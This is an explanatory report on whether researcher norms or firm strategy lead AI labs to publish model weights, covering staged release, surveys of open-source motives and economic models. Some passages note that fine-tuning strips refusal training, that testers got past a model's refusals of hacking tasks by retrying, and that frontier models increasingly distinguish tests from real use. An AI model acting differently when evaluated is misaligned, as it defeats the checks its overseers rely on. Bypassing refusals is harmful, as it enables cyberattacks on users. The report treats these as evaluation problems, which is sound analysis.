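# Why AI labs release powerful model weights: researcher norms or firm strategy

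## What a weight release involves and how its causes can be told apart

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, including Meta, with its Llama models, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Others, including Anthropic, keep the weights private and sell access to the model. OpenAI has published the weights of some models and kept others private.

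Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so it is not obvious why a company would give the weights away. One explanation is researcher norms, meaning that AI researchers expect one another to share their work and judge colleagues by whether they do. The other is firm strategy, meaning that a firm's leaders publish weights because they expect to gain revenue, market position or political standing. People who want labs to test powerful models first, and to release them in steps, need to know which explanation is right so that they know whom to convince and how.

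### Open-weight, open-source and the steps between

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can use a closed model only through its developer's products or through a paid interface (an API) to which other programs send requests. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires more than downloadable weights. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

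Hardly any well-known release comes close. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined supplied the required information about data. Llama's licence also falls short, because Meta restricts what users may do with the model. The missing parts limit what outsiders can learn. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a model that the research institute Ai2 published with its data. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it, an experiment nobody can run with weights alone.

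Several arrangements fall between a secret model and one like Olmo. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What people outside the lab get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
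| Hosted | Use through the developer's own application | Midjourney |
| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The staged level is a little out of place because it describes movement along the scale, while the other five describe positions on it. Most of the releases people argue about today are at the downloadable level.

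Using a downloaded model also requires the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) found that running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, took eight high-end Nvidia chips even at reduced numerical precision. The chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Publishing the weights of a very large model therefore mostly makes it usable by companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals, along with hosting services that rent it out to everyone else.

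### Why nobody can take a release back

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes weight release as a one-way step. A lab can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which itself publishes weights.) Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

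The developer also gives up most of its means of control. With a closed model, the company can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes all of these as permanently lost once the weights are released. The released model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but this is a weak barrier. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of their hacking tasks without fine-tuning, by trying a few more times.

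How much a release gives away depends on how good the model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on a general index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have stronger models that they have not shown to anyone.

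### Staged release and pre-release safety evaluation

Staged release means giving access in steps and checking for harm before each step. The steps can be divided by model size, user group, or kind of access. GPT-2, released in stages by model size in 2019, was the first well-known case. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with research papers, then opening an API, and publishing the weights last.

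Z.ai followed roughly this order with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even so, in an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

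Staged release protects people only while the developer alone has the weights. A developer that gives users access through its own servers can stop the release at any step, but once it sends the weights to a chosen group, any member can pass them on. Weights can leak even when access is hosted. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

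Pre-release safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and failures before others get access to it. For a closed model, evaluators can test the system as the company intends to run it, with filters and monitoring on. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators must instead measure what a capable attacker could make of the weights, by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes themselves. Ordinary testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Deliberate tampering gives a better idea of the upper end, though presumably only for the attacks that evaluators think to try. A further difficulty is that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

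A bad test result does not settle whether to publish a model, because a similar one may already be free to download. Evaluators therefore also ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Tse and colleagues would require the most extensive testing for a release that surpasses the closed models and much less for one well below them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges the weakness of this approach, which is that a long series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

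### Who decides

Several groups of people play a part when a lab releases a model. Researchers build the model, and some of them propose or urge its release. Executives approve or refuse the release, within limits set by investors and governments. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not regard the risk from recent models as unacceptable. Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Government permission makes a release possible but does not explain why the firm wanted one.

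A norm that researchers hold explains a release only if executives would have decided differently without it. Suppose every researcher at a lab believes in openness, but the chief executive publishes the weights to undercut a rival's prices. Everybody can observe the norm, but the lab would have released the weights without it.

Researcher norms might influence executives' decisions to release weights in several ways. Some executives used to be researchers and still share the norm, and others may be persuaded by their staff. Executives may also give in because good researchers would otherwise leave or turn down the job. This last possibility partly fits both main explanations, because an executive who publishes weights to recruit is acting strategically, but the strategy works only if researchers care about openness. Webster lists talent among the things Chinese startups gain from release,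 along with attention, investment and some relief from the shortage of chips for serving users.

The general pattern of releases does not show whether norms or strategy drive them. Solaiman considered personal values a large factor in release decisions, and found that the most open models came from small organisations founded on openness, such as EleutherAI, while large companies had become more closed. One would expect this pattern if norms matter, but also if strategy does, since a volunteer collective has no paying customers to lose. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects and judged that earlier evidence on developers' motives was largely anecdotal.

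### Four tests

Better evidence comes from situations in which the two explanations lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If researchers' norms drive release | If firm strategy drives release |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's market position changes but its staff do not | The firm keeps its release policy | The firm changes its policy to suit the new position |
| The staff change but the market position does not | Policy moves towards the newcomers' views | The firm keeps its policy |
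| What decision-makers say in private | They give the same reasons as in public, and accept some losses for them | They talk about rivals, customers, regulators and recruits |
| What the firm holds back | Only what law, privacy or safety requires | Whatever rivals could copy or customers would pay for |

The market test assumes that a lab trailing its competitors loses little by publishing its weights, because it has little to sell. Once it leads, the weights it gives away compete with its own paid service. But a lab usually gains position by building a stronger model, which is also more dangerous, so researchers who favour openness might themselves ask to keep it closed. Looking at how the lab treats its weaker models can help separate safety from commercial motives. A lab has no strong safety reason to withhold a model that is no better than those already free to download, but it might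 have a commercial one.

The order of events matters when staff changes are used as evidence. Executives hire and dismiss researchers, so a new strategy can cause departures. If researchers who favor openness resign after their lab stops releasing weights, their leaving cannot have caused that decision. The norm explanation is better supported when researchers leave for unrelated reasons and the policy changes afterwards. If norms work through hiring, labs should also become more open when researchers are scarce and have several job offers.

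Private statements mostly come to light through leaks and lawsuits, so the record is patchy. Their value as evidence also depends on who made them. Linåker and colleagues cite a leaked memo in which Google developers warned that the company had "no moat" against open source and urged it to own the ecosystem around open models. The memo's reasoning is thoroughly strategic, but because it came from developers, it is better evidence of how staff argue with their superiors than of why the superiors decide as they do.

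A scientific norm of openness ought to cover training data and code, because other researchers cannot reproduce a model from its weights alone. Mozilla's sixteen releases without adequate data information are therefore evidence of strategy, but only weak evidence, because Solaiman notes that developers also withhold data over intellectual property, consent and privacy, and withhold training code for fear of misuse. A lab that sincerely values openness might still withhold its data on a lawyer's advice. A lab that publishes its second-best model and charges for its best one gives clearer evidence of strategy, unless it can show that the best one is too dangerous to publish. Webster writes that China "apparently shares its best with everyone", but this may not reflect researcher norms, because a startup without enough chips could not have served many paying users anyway.

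Public statements are weak evidence for either explanation, because executives know that recruits, customers, regulators and investors are listening. Praising openness requires no sacrifice and pleases most of that audience. Commercial explanations are not necessarily more honest, since they can also be meant to please. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Llama would improve as more people used it, he was also telling shareholders why the company gave away an expensive product. Similarly, a firm that wants to charge for access has a strong incentive to say that it is closing its model for safety. Statements deserve more trust when they go against the speaker's interests, such as when an executive tells investors that a release will lose money.

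The same caution applies to politicians. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers concluded that China had committed to open weights. Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and points out that Xi asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

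## The case that researchers' norms drive release

Many people who build AI models learned their skills in university science or open-source programming. Both communities expect members to publish what they make and think less of people who keep useful work to themselves. According to the norm explanation, researchers brought this expectation into AI companies, so they see publishing a model's weights as normal and think a lab needs a good reason not to.

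### Scientific norms and the free-software ethic

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known description of scientists' norms. He listed four, and the most relevant here is shared ownership, which he called "communism". He argued that every discovery belongs to the whole scientific community because it builds on other people's work, and that the discoverer may claim only recognition and esteem. Recognition depends on publication, so ambitious scientists race to publish first. Scientists disapprove of secrecy even when nobody profits from it. Merton gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but thought him "selfish and anti-social".

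Researchers do not have to be selfless for their norms to drive release. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, points out that shared ownership is compatible with personal recognition, and that disinterestedness, another of Merton's four norms, describes scientific institutions rather than individual scientists. A researcher who presses for release because a widely used model will build their reputation is still following the norm of shared ownership. Merton also thought that scientists internalise these norms to varying degrees, so that they feel them as conscience as well as outside pressure. If he was right, some researchers who leave a university for a company will still want to publish, even if nobody at the company objects to secrecy.

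Free-software developers similarly hold that anyone who has a program should be able to read its source code, change it and pass it on. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, describe a community with its own canonical texts and licences, in which "hacker" is a term of honour for someone who enjoys solving programming problems and shares the results. In their survey of 684 open-source developers, 83% agreed at least somewhat that the hacker community was a primary source of their identity.

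A paper that explains how a model works mostly satisfies a scientist, but a free-software developer wants the model itself and permission to alter it. The argument that norms lead labs to release weights, rather than papers, therefore depends more on the norms of free software than on Merton's norms of science.

Merton inferred the norms partly from scientists' indignation when somebody broke them, and there is similar evidence in AI. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and called it open source, the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Open-source developers objected. Osborne's *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the head of the Open Source Initiative, who accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Meta presumably wanted the label because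 developers respect it. The norm is evidently real, but a company can seek that respect without fully complying.

### How machine learning came to expect openness

Linåker and colleagues write that in 2007 machine learning researchers were still complaining about how little open-source software the field had. Since then, a grassroots community has built scikit-learn, a free library of standard methods, and Google and Meta have released TensorFlow and PyTorch, frameworks for building and training neural networks. Researchers also began posting their papers on free preprint servers and sharing datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and Common Crawl, a collection of web pages.

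After years of argument about whether language models could be released responsibly, developers have since 2021 often published the weights along with the paper or announcement. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held almost two million of them when Linåker and colleagues wrote, and 1% of the models accounted for 99% of the downloads. Most people who upload a model therefore reach almost nobody and can hardly be doing it for market share, though some may just want free storage.

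On this reading of the history, researchers extended the expectation of sharing from papers to code and data, and then to models. Someone who has relied on other people's code and models since their first student project may feel that withholding their own is taking without giving back. But companies paid for much of the code that created this expectation. If Google and Meta published their frameworks for commercial reasons, then firm strategy helped create the norm, and researchers' belief in openness today partly results from what firms wanted ten years ago.

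### What motivates open-source contributors

Most of the research on why people give away technical work concerns open-source software. Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake, for example because it is fun or challenging. An extrinsic motive is an outside reward or pressure, such as pay. People can also internalise an outside pressure until they treat it as their own, as when a programmer who uses free software comes to feel they should contribute in return. Researchers usually count reputation and learning as internalised motives too.

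Many of these motives are unrelated to norms. Someone who writes free software because it is fun would do so even if nobody expected it. Lakhani and Wolf therefore separate enjoyment from obligation to a community. They class obligation as intrinsic too, because people can follow a group's principles for their own sake. Only obligation, belief in openness and the wish for peers' approval are good evidence of a norm.

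Lakhani and Wolf surveyed developers from 287 projects in 2001 and 2002, and asked each to choose up to three reasons for contributing. About 40% were in effect paid to contribute, because they received money for it or a supervisor knew they did it during working hours. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, asked 242 contributors similar questions in the summer of 2020. Their percentages are much higher because they let people agree or disagree with each of 21 possible reasons.

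| Motive | Lakhani and Wolf: chose it among up to three reasons | Gerosa and colleagues: agreed that it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment or intellectual stimulation | 45% | 91% |
| Learning and improving skills | 41% | 93% |
| Helping others (altruism) | Not listed | 85% |
| Working with the team or community (kinship) | 20% | 80% |
| Belief that source code should be open | 33% | 80% |
| Obligation to give something back | 29% | No figure given |
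| Career or professional status | 18% | 67% |
| Pay | Not listed | 28% |

The figures of 91% for fun, 85% for altruism and 80% for kinship are averages over related statements. In the earlier survey, the most common reason was that developers needed the software themselves, which 59% chose.

The 80% agreement that source code should be open is weaker evidence of a norm than it may seem, because agreeing with a statement is easy. Before Gerosa and colleagues showed respondents the list, they asked them to explain in their own words why they had started contributing and why they continued. Only 13% gave an ideological reason for starting, and 9% for continuing. Lakhani and Wolf sorted their respondents into four groups by motive, and the group driven mainly by obligation and belief in open code was the smallest, at 19%. The best predictor of how many hours people worked was how creative they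 felt on the project, followed by pay and liking the team. Belief in open code was not among the significant predictors.

Other results are more favourable to the norm explanation. Lakhani and Wolf found that paid contributors cited belief in open code (31% against 35%) and obligation to the community (27% against 30%) about as often as volunteers did. People seem to keep the norm when they are paid, which matters because most people who build very large models are employees. Gerosa and colleagues found that, compared with novices, contributors with at least fifteen years' experience had 4.6 times the odds of giving ideology as a reason to continue and 5.6 times the odds of giving altruism, but also 5.2 times the odds of mentioning pay. These veterans' motives are relevant because senior people usually have more say over what a project does.

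Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What Motivates Whom?*, compared 85 software practitioners who had never contributed to open source with 123 who had. Learning was the newcomers' leading motive in nearly every demographic group, and career advancement also ranked high. Experienced contributors valued learning too, but often alongside career, enjoyment or helping others. Core contributors were more likely than casual ones to rate career advancement highly (62% against 47%), and also financial incentives (30% against 17%), so the people most involved in a project are not necessarily the most idealistic. The survey provides little direct evidence about norms, because belief in openness was not one of the seven motives it covered. Most respondents also came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

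All three surveys have the same weakness as evidence about AI labs. They describe people who contribute to open source or have some interest in doing so, and such people tend to think well of sharing. Gerosa and colleagues acknowledge that contributors who had quit might have had other motives, and that people may misremember why they began. None of the studies compared developers who share their work with similar developers who do not, which would be necessary to find out whether a norm leads to release.

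### Why AI developers say they publish

Linåker and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with people who worked on open language models, at organisations ranging from volunteer groups to Meta, so their evidence is more directly relevant to the question. They sorted the motives into social, economic and technological ones.

Several of the social motives are fairly pure norms. Staff at publicly funded bodies felt they owed the public their results. A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, pointed out that taxpayers had paid for the 800,000 hours of processor time used to train its model Teuken-7B. Others wanted to keep the benefits of AI from being concentrated in one company or country, or to serve speakers of Thai, Polish and African languages, whom most models neglect. A participant in BigScience, a volunteer project, said that labs release models to gain recognition and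 influence opinion about who is doing the best work. That motive is close to the reward Merton described, although a firm might also seek recognition for marketing purposes.

One technological motive for release is scientific reproducibility. EleutherAI, BigScience and OpenGPT-X, the consortium behind Teuken-7B, all began by trying to recreate OpenAI's GPT-2 or GPT-3 in the open. A lab at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, set out to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model and publish the ingredients, partly because DeepSeek had released the weights without the datasets or training framework. People who held a scientific norm would be expected to want the ingredients as well as the weights. The same developer also said that companies contribute to open-source projects hoping to become famous.

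Interviewees raised economic motives at least as readily. Developers in Thailand and Germany said that no local company could match the American firms on its own, so they had to build on each other's work. A developer at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, said that nobody would know how good a purely internal model was. The interviewee from Meta described promoting Llama on other companies' phones, augmented-reality glasses and medical devices.

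The interviews show that all these motives exist, but not which of them decided any particular release. Linåker and colleagues chose projects that were already open and active, so their sample could not include a lab that considered publishing and refused. People with similar training also gave reasons that suited their employers, with public duty prominent at the public institutes and product distribution at Meta. This suggests that the employer shapes the reasons at least as much as the profession does, though a single interview at Meta is limited evidence.

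Osborne studied companies' decisions to donate AI software projects to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A company that donates a project hands control of it to a neutral body. He examined 43 donations made between 2018 and 2022, read the donors' pitches and announcements, collected questionnaires from maintainers of 16 of the projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. Of the questionnaire respondents, 38% said developers had driven the decision, 44% said managers, and 13% said people who were both, such as startup founders. Some interviewees spoke of giving back to a community whose work they used, and one said his team had donated its project "just for our own satisfaction".

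This is the most direct evidence that technical staff initiate openness within companies, but it is limited. The percentages come from 16 respondents, of whom six named developers, seven named managers and two named both. The respondents maintained the donated projects, and people tend to remember their own part in a decision. Osborne concludes that companies' incentives "ultimately matter above all". Every respondent rated attracting outside contributors as important, and 88% said the same of wider adoption. Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, which he discloses as a possible source of bias, though his funding was independent.

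These donations also differ from releasing weights because the donated software was already open, so the companies were deciding who should manage it, not whether to publish it. Osborne expects some of the same motives to apply to models, including reputation, adoption, lower development costs and influence over standards, but says this is speculation for now.

### Projects with little to sell

Researchers' norms are easiest to see at organisations with hardly any revenue to protect. EleutherAI, which started as a grassroots group and is now backed by a non-profit, has published language models and widely used tools for training and testing them. Its representative told Linåker and colleagues that, unlike a company, it had no interest in making others more dependent on it. A company that publishes a model to build an ecosystem around its products wants that dependence. EleutherAI's core team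 keeps the final say over its most popular tools, but says it does so to prevent careless changes from breaking the systems of thousands of users.

BigScience was much larger. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations worked on BLOOM, a multilingual model published under a licence that restricted harmful uses. The volunteers joined to learn, to publish research and to contribute to the field. But the French government subsidised the computing time, on the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Hugging Face coordinated the work, with between 12 and 45 people on it full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief science officer held final authority over the project. Hugging Face is a company whose platform depends on people sharing models, so it had strategic reasons to help. According to one participant, what it learned from the project shaped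 the platform and several of its software libraries.

Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data as well as its weights, which is more than a company would need to release to attract users. One of its developers described to Linåker and colleagues how the institute benefits. Outside researchers had studied "glitch tokens", odd fragments of text that make a model fail in repeatable ways, and had traced the failures partly to fragments that appeared too rarely in training. Public training data makes such an explanation much easier to check. Ai2's staff followed up the finding and improved their own models. Like BigScience, Ai2 depends on outside funding, and its partners and donors gain some influence over its work.

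EleutherAI, BigScience and Ai2 show that people who believe in openness can produce and publish serious models when somebody else covers the cost, but they do not show what happens when openness is expensive for the organisation itself.

### From cheap code to expensive models

Nearly all the survey evidence concerns code, which is cheap to give away. The volunteers surveyed by Lakhani and Wolf spent about 12 hours a week on open-source projects, time worth roughly $354 at the average American programmer's wage in 2001. At that rate, more than 5,000 volunteers would have to work for a year to donate $100 million worth of time, and a leading model costs more than that to train. Volunteers also give away their own time, whereas a researcher who wants to publish a large model is asking the company to give away something it paid for.

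High training costs don't rule out the norm explanation, however, because the lab has already spent that money by the time of release, and copying a file costs almost nothing. The remaining cost is lost sales, so a mild preference for openness among the staff might be enough to get weights released at a lab with no paying customers, but not at one that sells access to the same model.

Earlier research that Osborne reviews found that individuals contribute to open source mostly for social and technological reasons, and companies mostly for economic and technological ones, so companies do not simply take on their employees' motives. Individual contributors generally accept companies' involvement as long as the companies respect community norms. This gives norms some influence over how a firm behaves once it takes part, but does not explain why it chose to.

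Reciprocity is probably weaker for models than for code. Open-source programmers improve a shared program piece by piece and send their changes back. Most developers of open language models train the model with little outside help and then release it. Studies that Linåker and colleagues review found that users flock to a new model, adapt it to their needs, and soon move on to the next. The original developer gets feedback and publicity but seldom a better version of the same model, so there is less of the mutual help that makes open-source contributors feel obliged to one another.

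Another difference is that most open-source programs could not do much harm in the wrong hands, so contributors rarely had to weigh openness against public safety. The surveys did not measure how many people who believe in openness would make an exception for a model that can find and exploit security flaws.

The wish for recognition seems the motive most likely to persist when researchers release expensive models rather than cheap code. Researchers can become well known in their field when thousands of people download and study their model, while those who work on a closed product may get little public credit. The company pays for training, so a large budget gives researchers no reason to want recognition less. Companies know that researchers want it, and some use openness to recruit them.

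### How staff can influence a release they do not approve

Researchers may matter more than their formal authority suggests, because somebody has to propose a release before executives can approve it. The Fraunhofer developer told Linåker and colleagues that he and his supervisor began the grant proposal for OpenGPT-X in 2021 because they wanted, as scientists, to build a reproducible GPT-3. The funders paid for the project and the institutions agreed to it, but researchers had the idea of an open model. In Osborne's study, the maintainer of a machine-learning tool called Ludwig, who called the project his "baby", donated it to the foundation when his company reorganised and he left, because he feared it would otherwise die.

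Staff can also influence what a release contains. They know which data and code outsiders would need, they write the documentation, and they can plan for publication from the start, for instance by avoiding data that the lab could not legally share. An executive who cares only whether the model is released may leave these decisions to them. If researchers have spent a year preparing to publish, it is harder for an executive to cancel the release than it would have been if no one had planned one.

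Researchers' norms could help cause a release even where executives approve it for commercial reasons, because without the researchers' proposal there would have been nothing to approve. This holds only if the executives wouldn't have had the idea themselves. Osborne's interviewees speculated that Meta donated PyTorch to make it the industry standard and drive out Google's TensorFlow. If so, Meta's leaders would have had little need for an idealistic engineer to suggest it. No PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire, however, so this is the view of outsiders. At a consulting firm, staff wanted to publish Kedro, a tool for data projects, and one of the tool's maintainers suspected that senior managers agreed only because clients were afraid of depending on a single supplier. In that case, the release may have needed both the staff's initiative and the clients' pressure.

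Staff probably have the most influence when executives have no strong preference, as with a research tool, a small model or one that a newer system has replaced. But executives follow a flagship model from the moment they approve its budget, so they are likely to have a view of their own by the time researchers propose publishing the weights.

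## The case that firm strategy drives release

Long before large language models existed, economists explained that companies give away valuable software because a firm can lose sales of one product and earn more on another. If AI companies reason the same way, executives would publish weights even if no researcher asked them to, and would stop once publishing was no longer profitable.

### Selling something else

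Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, explain when a company gains by releasing its own code. The release must raise its profit on a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when another becomes cheaper. The extra profit must also exceed what the company could have earned by selling the code. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away razors to sell blades. Hewlett-Packard, for example, released some of its software to help programmers make Linux, a free operating system, run on its machines.

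Chips and cloud services complement AI models. When weights are free, more companies can afford to build products on them. Those companies need computing power, so they buy chips or rent them from a cloud provider, and some of the money they would have paid a lab goes to the hardware seller instead. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, states more generally that a firm controlling a bottleneck, such as infrastructure or the relationship with customers, gains when the goods and services used alongside it become cheap.

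Advertising is a less direct complement to AI models. Free models may help people post more and advertisers make more ads, and a social media company can sell the ad space. Meta's chief executive said in 2024 that selling access to models "isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, 2026, *Competing for the Future of AI*).

Chip sales can grow quickly even when models become cheap to train, although the stock market at first seemed to contradict the argument about chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model it said it had trained very cheaply, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17% within days. Taboga thinks investors were reacting more to the claimed efficiency than to the free weights, because labs that can train good models on fewer chips might buy fewer. Nvidia's quarterly revenue still almost doubled over the following year, from $44 billion in February–April 2025 to $82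 billion twelve months later. Spending on AI was growing for many reasons, so these figures do not show how much of the increase came from free models.

Nvidia also publishes its own models, called Nemotron, and releases the training data and recipes for some of them. Publishing data would be a sign of scientific norms at most labs, but Nvidia also has a commercial reason to do it, since anyone who follows the recipes needs chips.

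### Standards and outside improvements

A firm may also want people to adopt its model widely, even if it sells no chips or cloud services. Developers who have built their tools and tests around one family of models tend to stay with it, and other companies design products to work with it. The firm can later charge for hosting, support or a better model. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this kind of motive "strategic market openness" and expects it to last because it comes from competition between the leading firms. Developers have adopted Alibaba's Qwen models widely, publishing more than 150,000 variants of them on Hugging Face by August 2026.

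Adoption is also supposed to bring improvements from outside, but this is less certain. When Netscape released part of its browser's code in 1998, it received only about two dozen contributions from outside developers in the first year. Lerner and Tirole attribute this mainly to tangled code that outsiders could not easily work on, and partly to suspicion of Netscape's intentions. Outside help is less direct with AI models. The lab can learn from users' fine-tuning methods, bug reports and published data when it trains its next model.

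Jamison and Yu tried to measure this benefit by comparing 62 pairs of successive models. An additional 100 developers building on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. That increase is sizeable, but the average model in this part of their data had only about 24 such developers, and the estimate is statistically weak. Labs that are improving quickly may attract more developers, in which case the developers would not be the cause of the improvement.

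### Rivals, followers and governments

A free model can also hurt a competitor. Anyone who has the weights can offer the model as a service, so competition between hosts keeps its price close to the cost of renting chips. The leading lab must then cut its own prices or lose customers, which leaves it less money for its next model. At its release, R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies in which open-weight models were 70–90% cheaper than closed ones of equal ability.

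The damage to leaders has so far been smaller than these prices suggest. Taboga examined traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. The share going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but use of those models grew almost fortyfold because the market grew so quickly.

The harm from releasing weights may fall mainly on other labs that trail the leaders. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which it presented as an open-weight model close to the best closed ones. Within two days, shares of Z.ai, which traded as Zhipu, fell by 35%, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese lab, fell by 17%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%. Taboga warns that other news was moving prices at the time, including the war between the United States and Iran. Still, these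 results would have disappointed an executive who published weights mainly to weaken the American leaders.

A firm that trails its competitors also gives up little by publishing. Lerner and Tirole thought the temptation to publish was strongest for a company that was too small to compete with the leader or about to disappear from the market. But the firm must still expect some benefit from publishing, such as adoption, sales of complements or political support.

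Releasing a model openly can bring a company legal and political benefits. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation and disclosure duties, though a developer that charges for the model loses the exemption. Openness also appeals to politicians who worry about monopoly or want their country to have its own AI industry. These benefits give companies a reason to use the word "open" loosely. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that the term was often closer to aspiration or marketing than to a technical description.

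### A worked example

These gains and costs can be put into one inequality. A firm that cares only about profit releases a model if

complement profit + adoption value > lost model revenue + help to rivals.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They cover the period in which the model could earn money, and both firms gain equally from release.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit on complements | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
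| Value of wider adoption | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| **Total gain** | **$0.5bn** | **$0.5bn** |
| Lost model revenue | $4.0bn | $0.2bn |
| Help to rivals | $1.2bn | $0.1bn |
| **Total cost** | **$5.2bn** | **$0.3bn** |
| **Result of releasing** | **–$4.7bn** | **+$0.2bn** |

The leading lab keeps its model weights closed and the follower releases its own, although their executives may hold the same views about openness. If the follower caught up and began to sell as much as the leader, it would keep the weights of its next model closed.

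Researchers' norms could make a difference when a firm would lose little by releasing. In the example, if the follower's costs were $0.55 billion, it would lose only $0.05 billion by releasing, and executives might accept that to please their staff. The leader would lose $4.7 billion, so its executives would release only if they valued their researchers' approval at least that much.

With the other figures unchanged, even a leader would release its weights if it expected more than $5 billion in extra profit on complements. Few companies could expect that much, but Nvidia might. At its rate of sales in early 2026, a 1.5% increase would bring in about $5 billion more revenue a year, though not all of it would be profit.

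A release would take away only some of a lab's sales, since many customers would stay. Taboga cites a 2025 study of OpenRouter in which closed models handled about 80% of the traffic, even though their price was roughly six times that of open models, which performed about 90% as well. Customers were paying for reliability, for tools they had already set up, and for a supplier they could hold to a contract. A release also costs less revenue once a similar model is free, since customers who care most about price can already leave. Even a market leader might therefore publish its smaller or older models. OpenAI has done something like this with gpt-oss and Google with Gemma, while both keep their best models closed.

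The inequality leaves out uncertainty about the future. A release can't be undone, so executives who think their lab might soon take the lead have a reason to wait.

### What the economic models add

Economists have recently built more detailed models of this decision. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a game between a lab and a company that fine-tunes the lab's model for a special purpose. The lab chooses a degree of openness, ω, between 0 (no release at all) and 1 (fully open). For each unit of revenue the final product earns, the lab receives

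εω + δ(1 – ω),

where δ is the share it could negotiate for a closed model and ε is what openness is worth to its reputation. More openness also makes it cheaper for the other company to improve the model. The game takes the model's initial performance as given and leaves out competing labs.

Without regulation, the lab generally closes a strong model, even when openness would greatly help its reputation, because the model sells well without anyone else's improvements. It partly opens a weak model because few customers would pay full price for it and others' improvements increase the revenue that the two companies share. Qiu and colleagues compare this with Google's practice of publishing weaker models alongside stronger closed ones.

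Lost sales explain only part of this result. The game also subtracts a penalty from the lab's payoff when it releases a model. This penalty includes the burden of managing safety risks and rises with the model's performance. For a fully open, strong model, it is about as large as the most that reputation can add. The game therefore includes both a commercial reason and a safety reason to keep strong models closed, and a lab that behaved as the game predicts might be acting on either.

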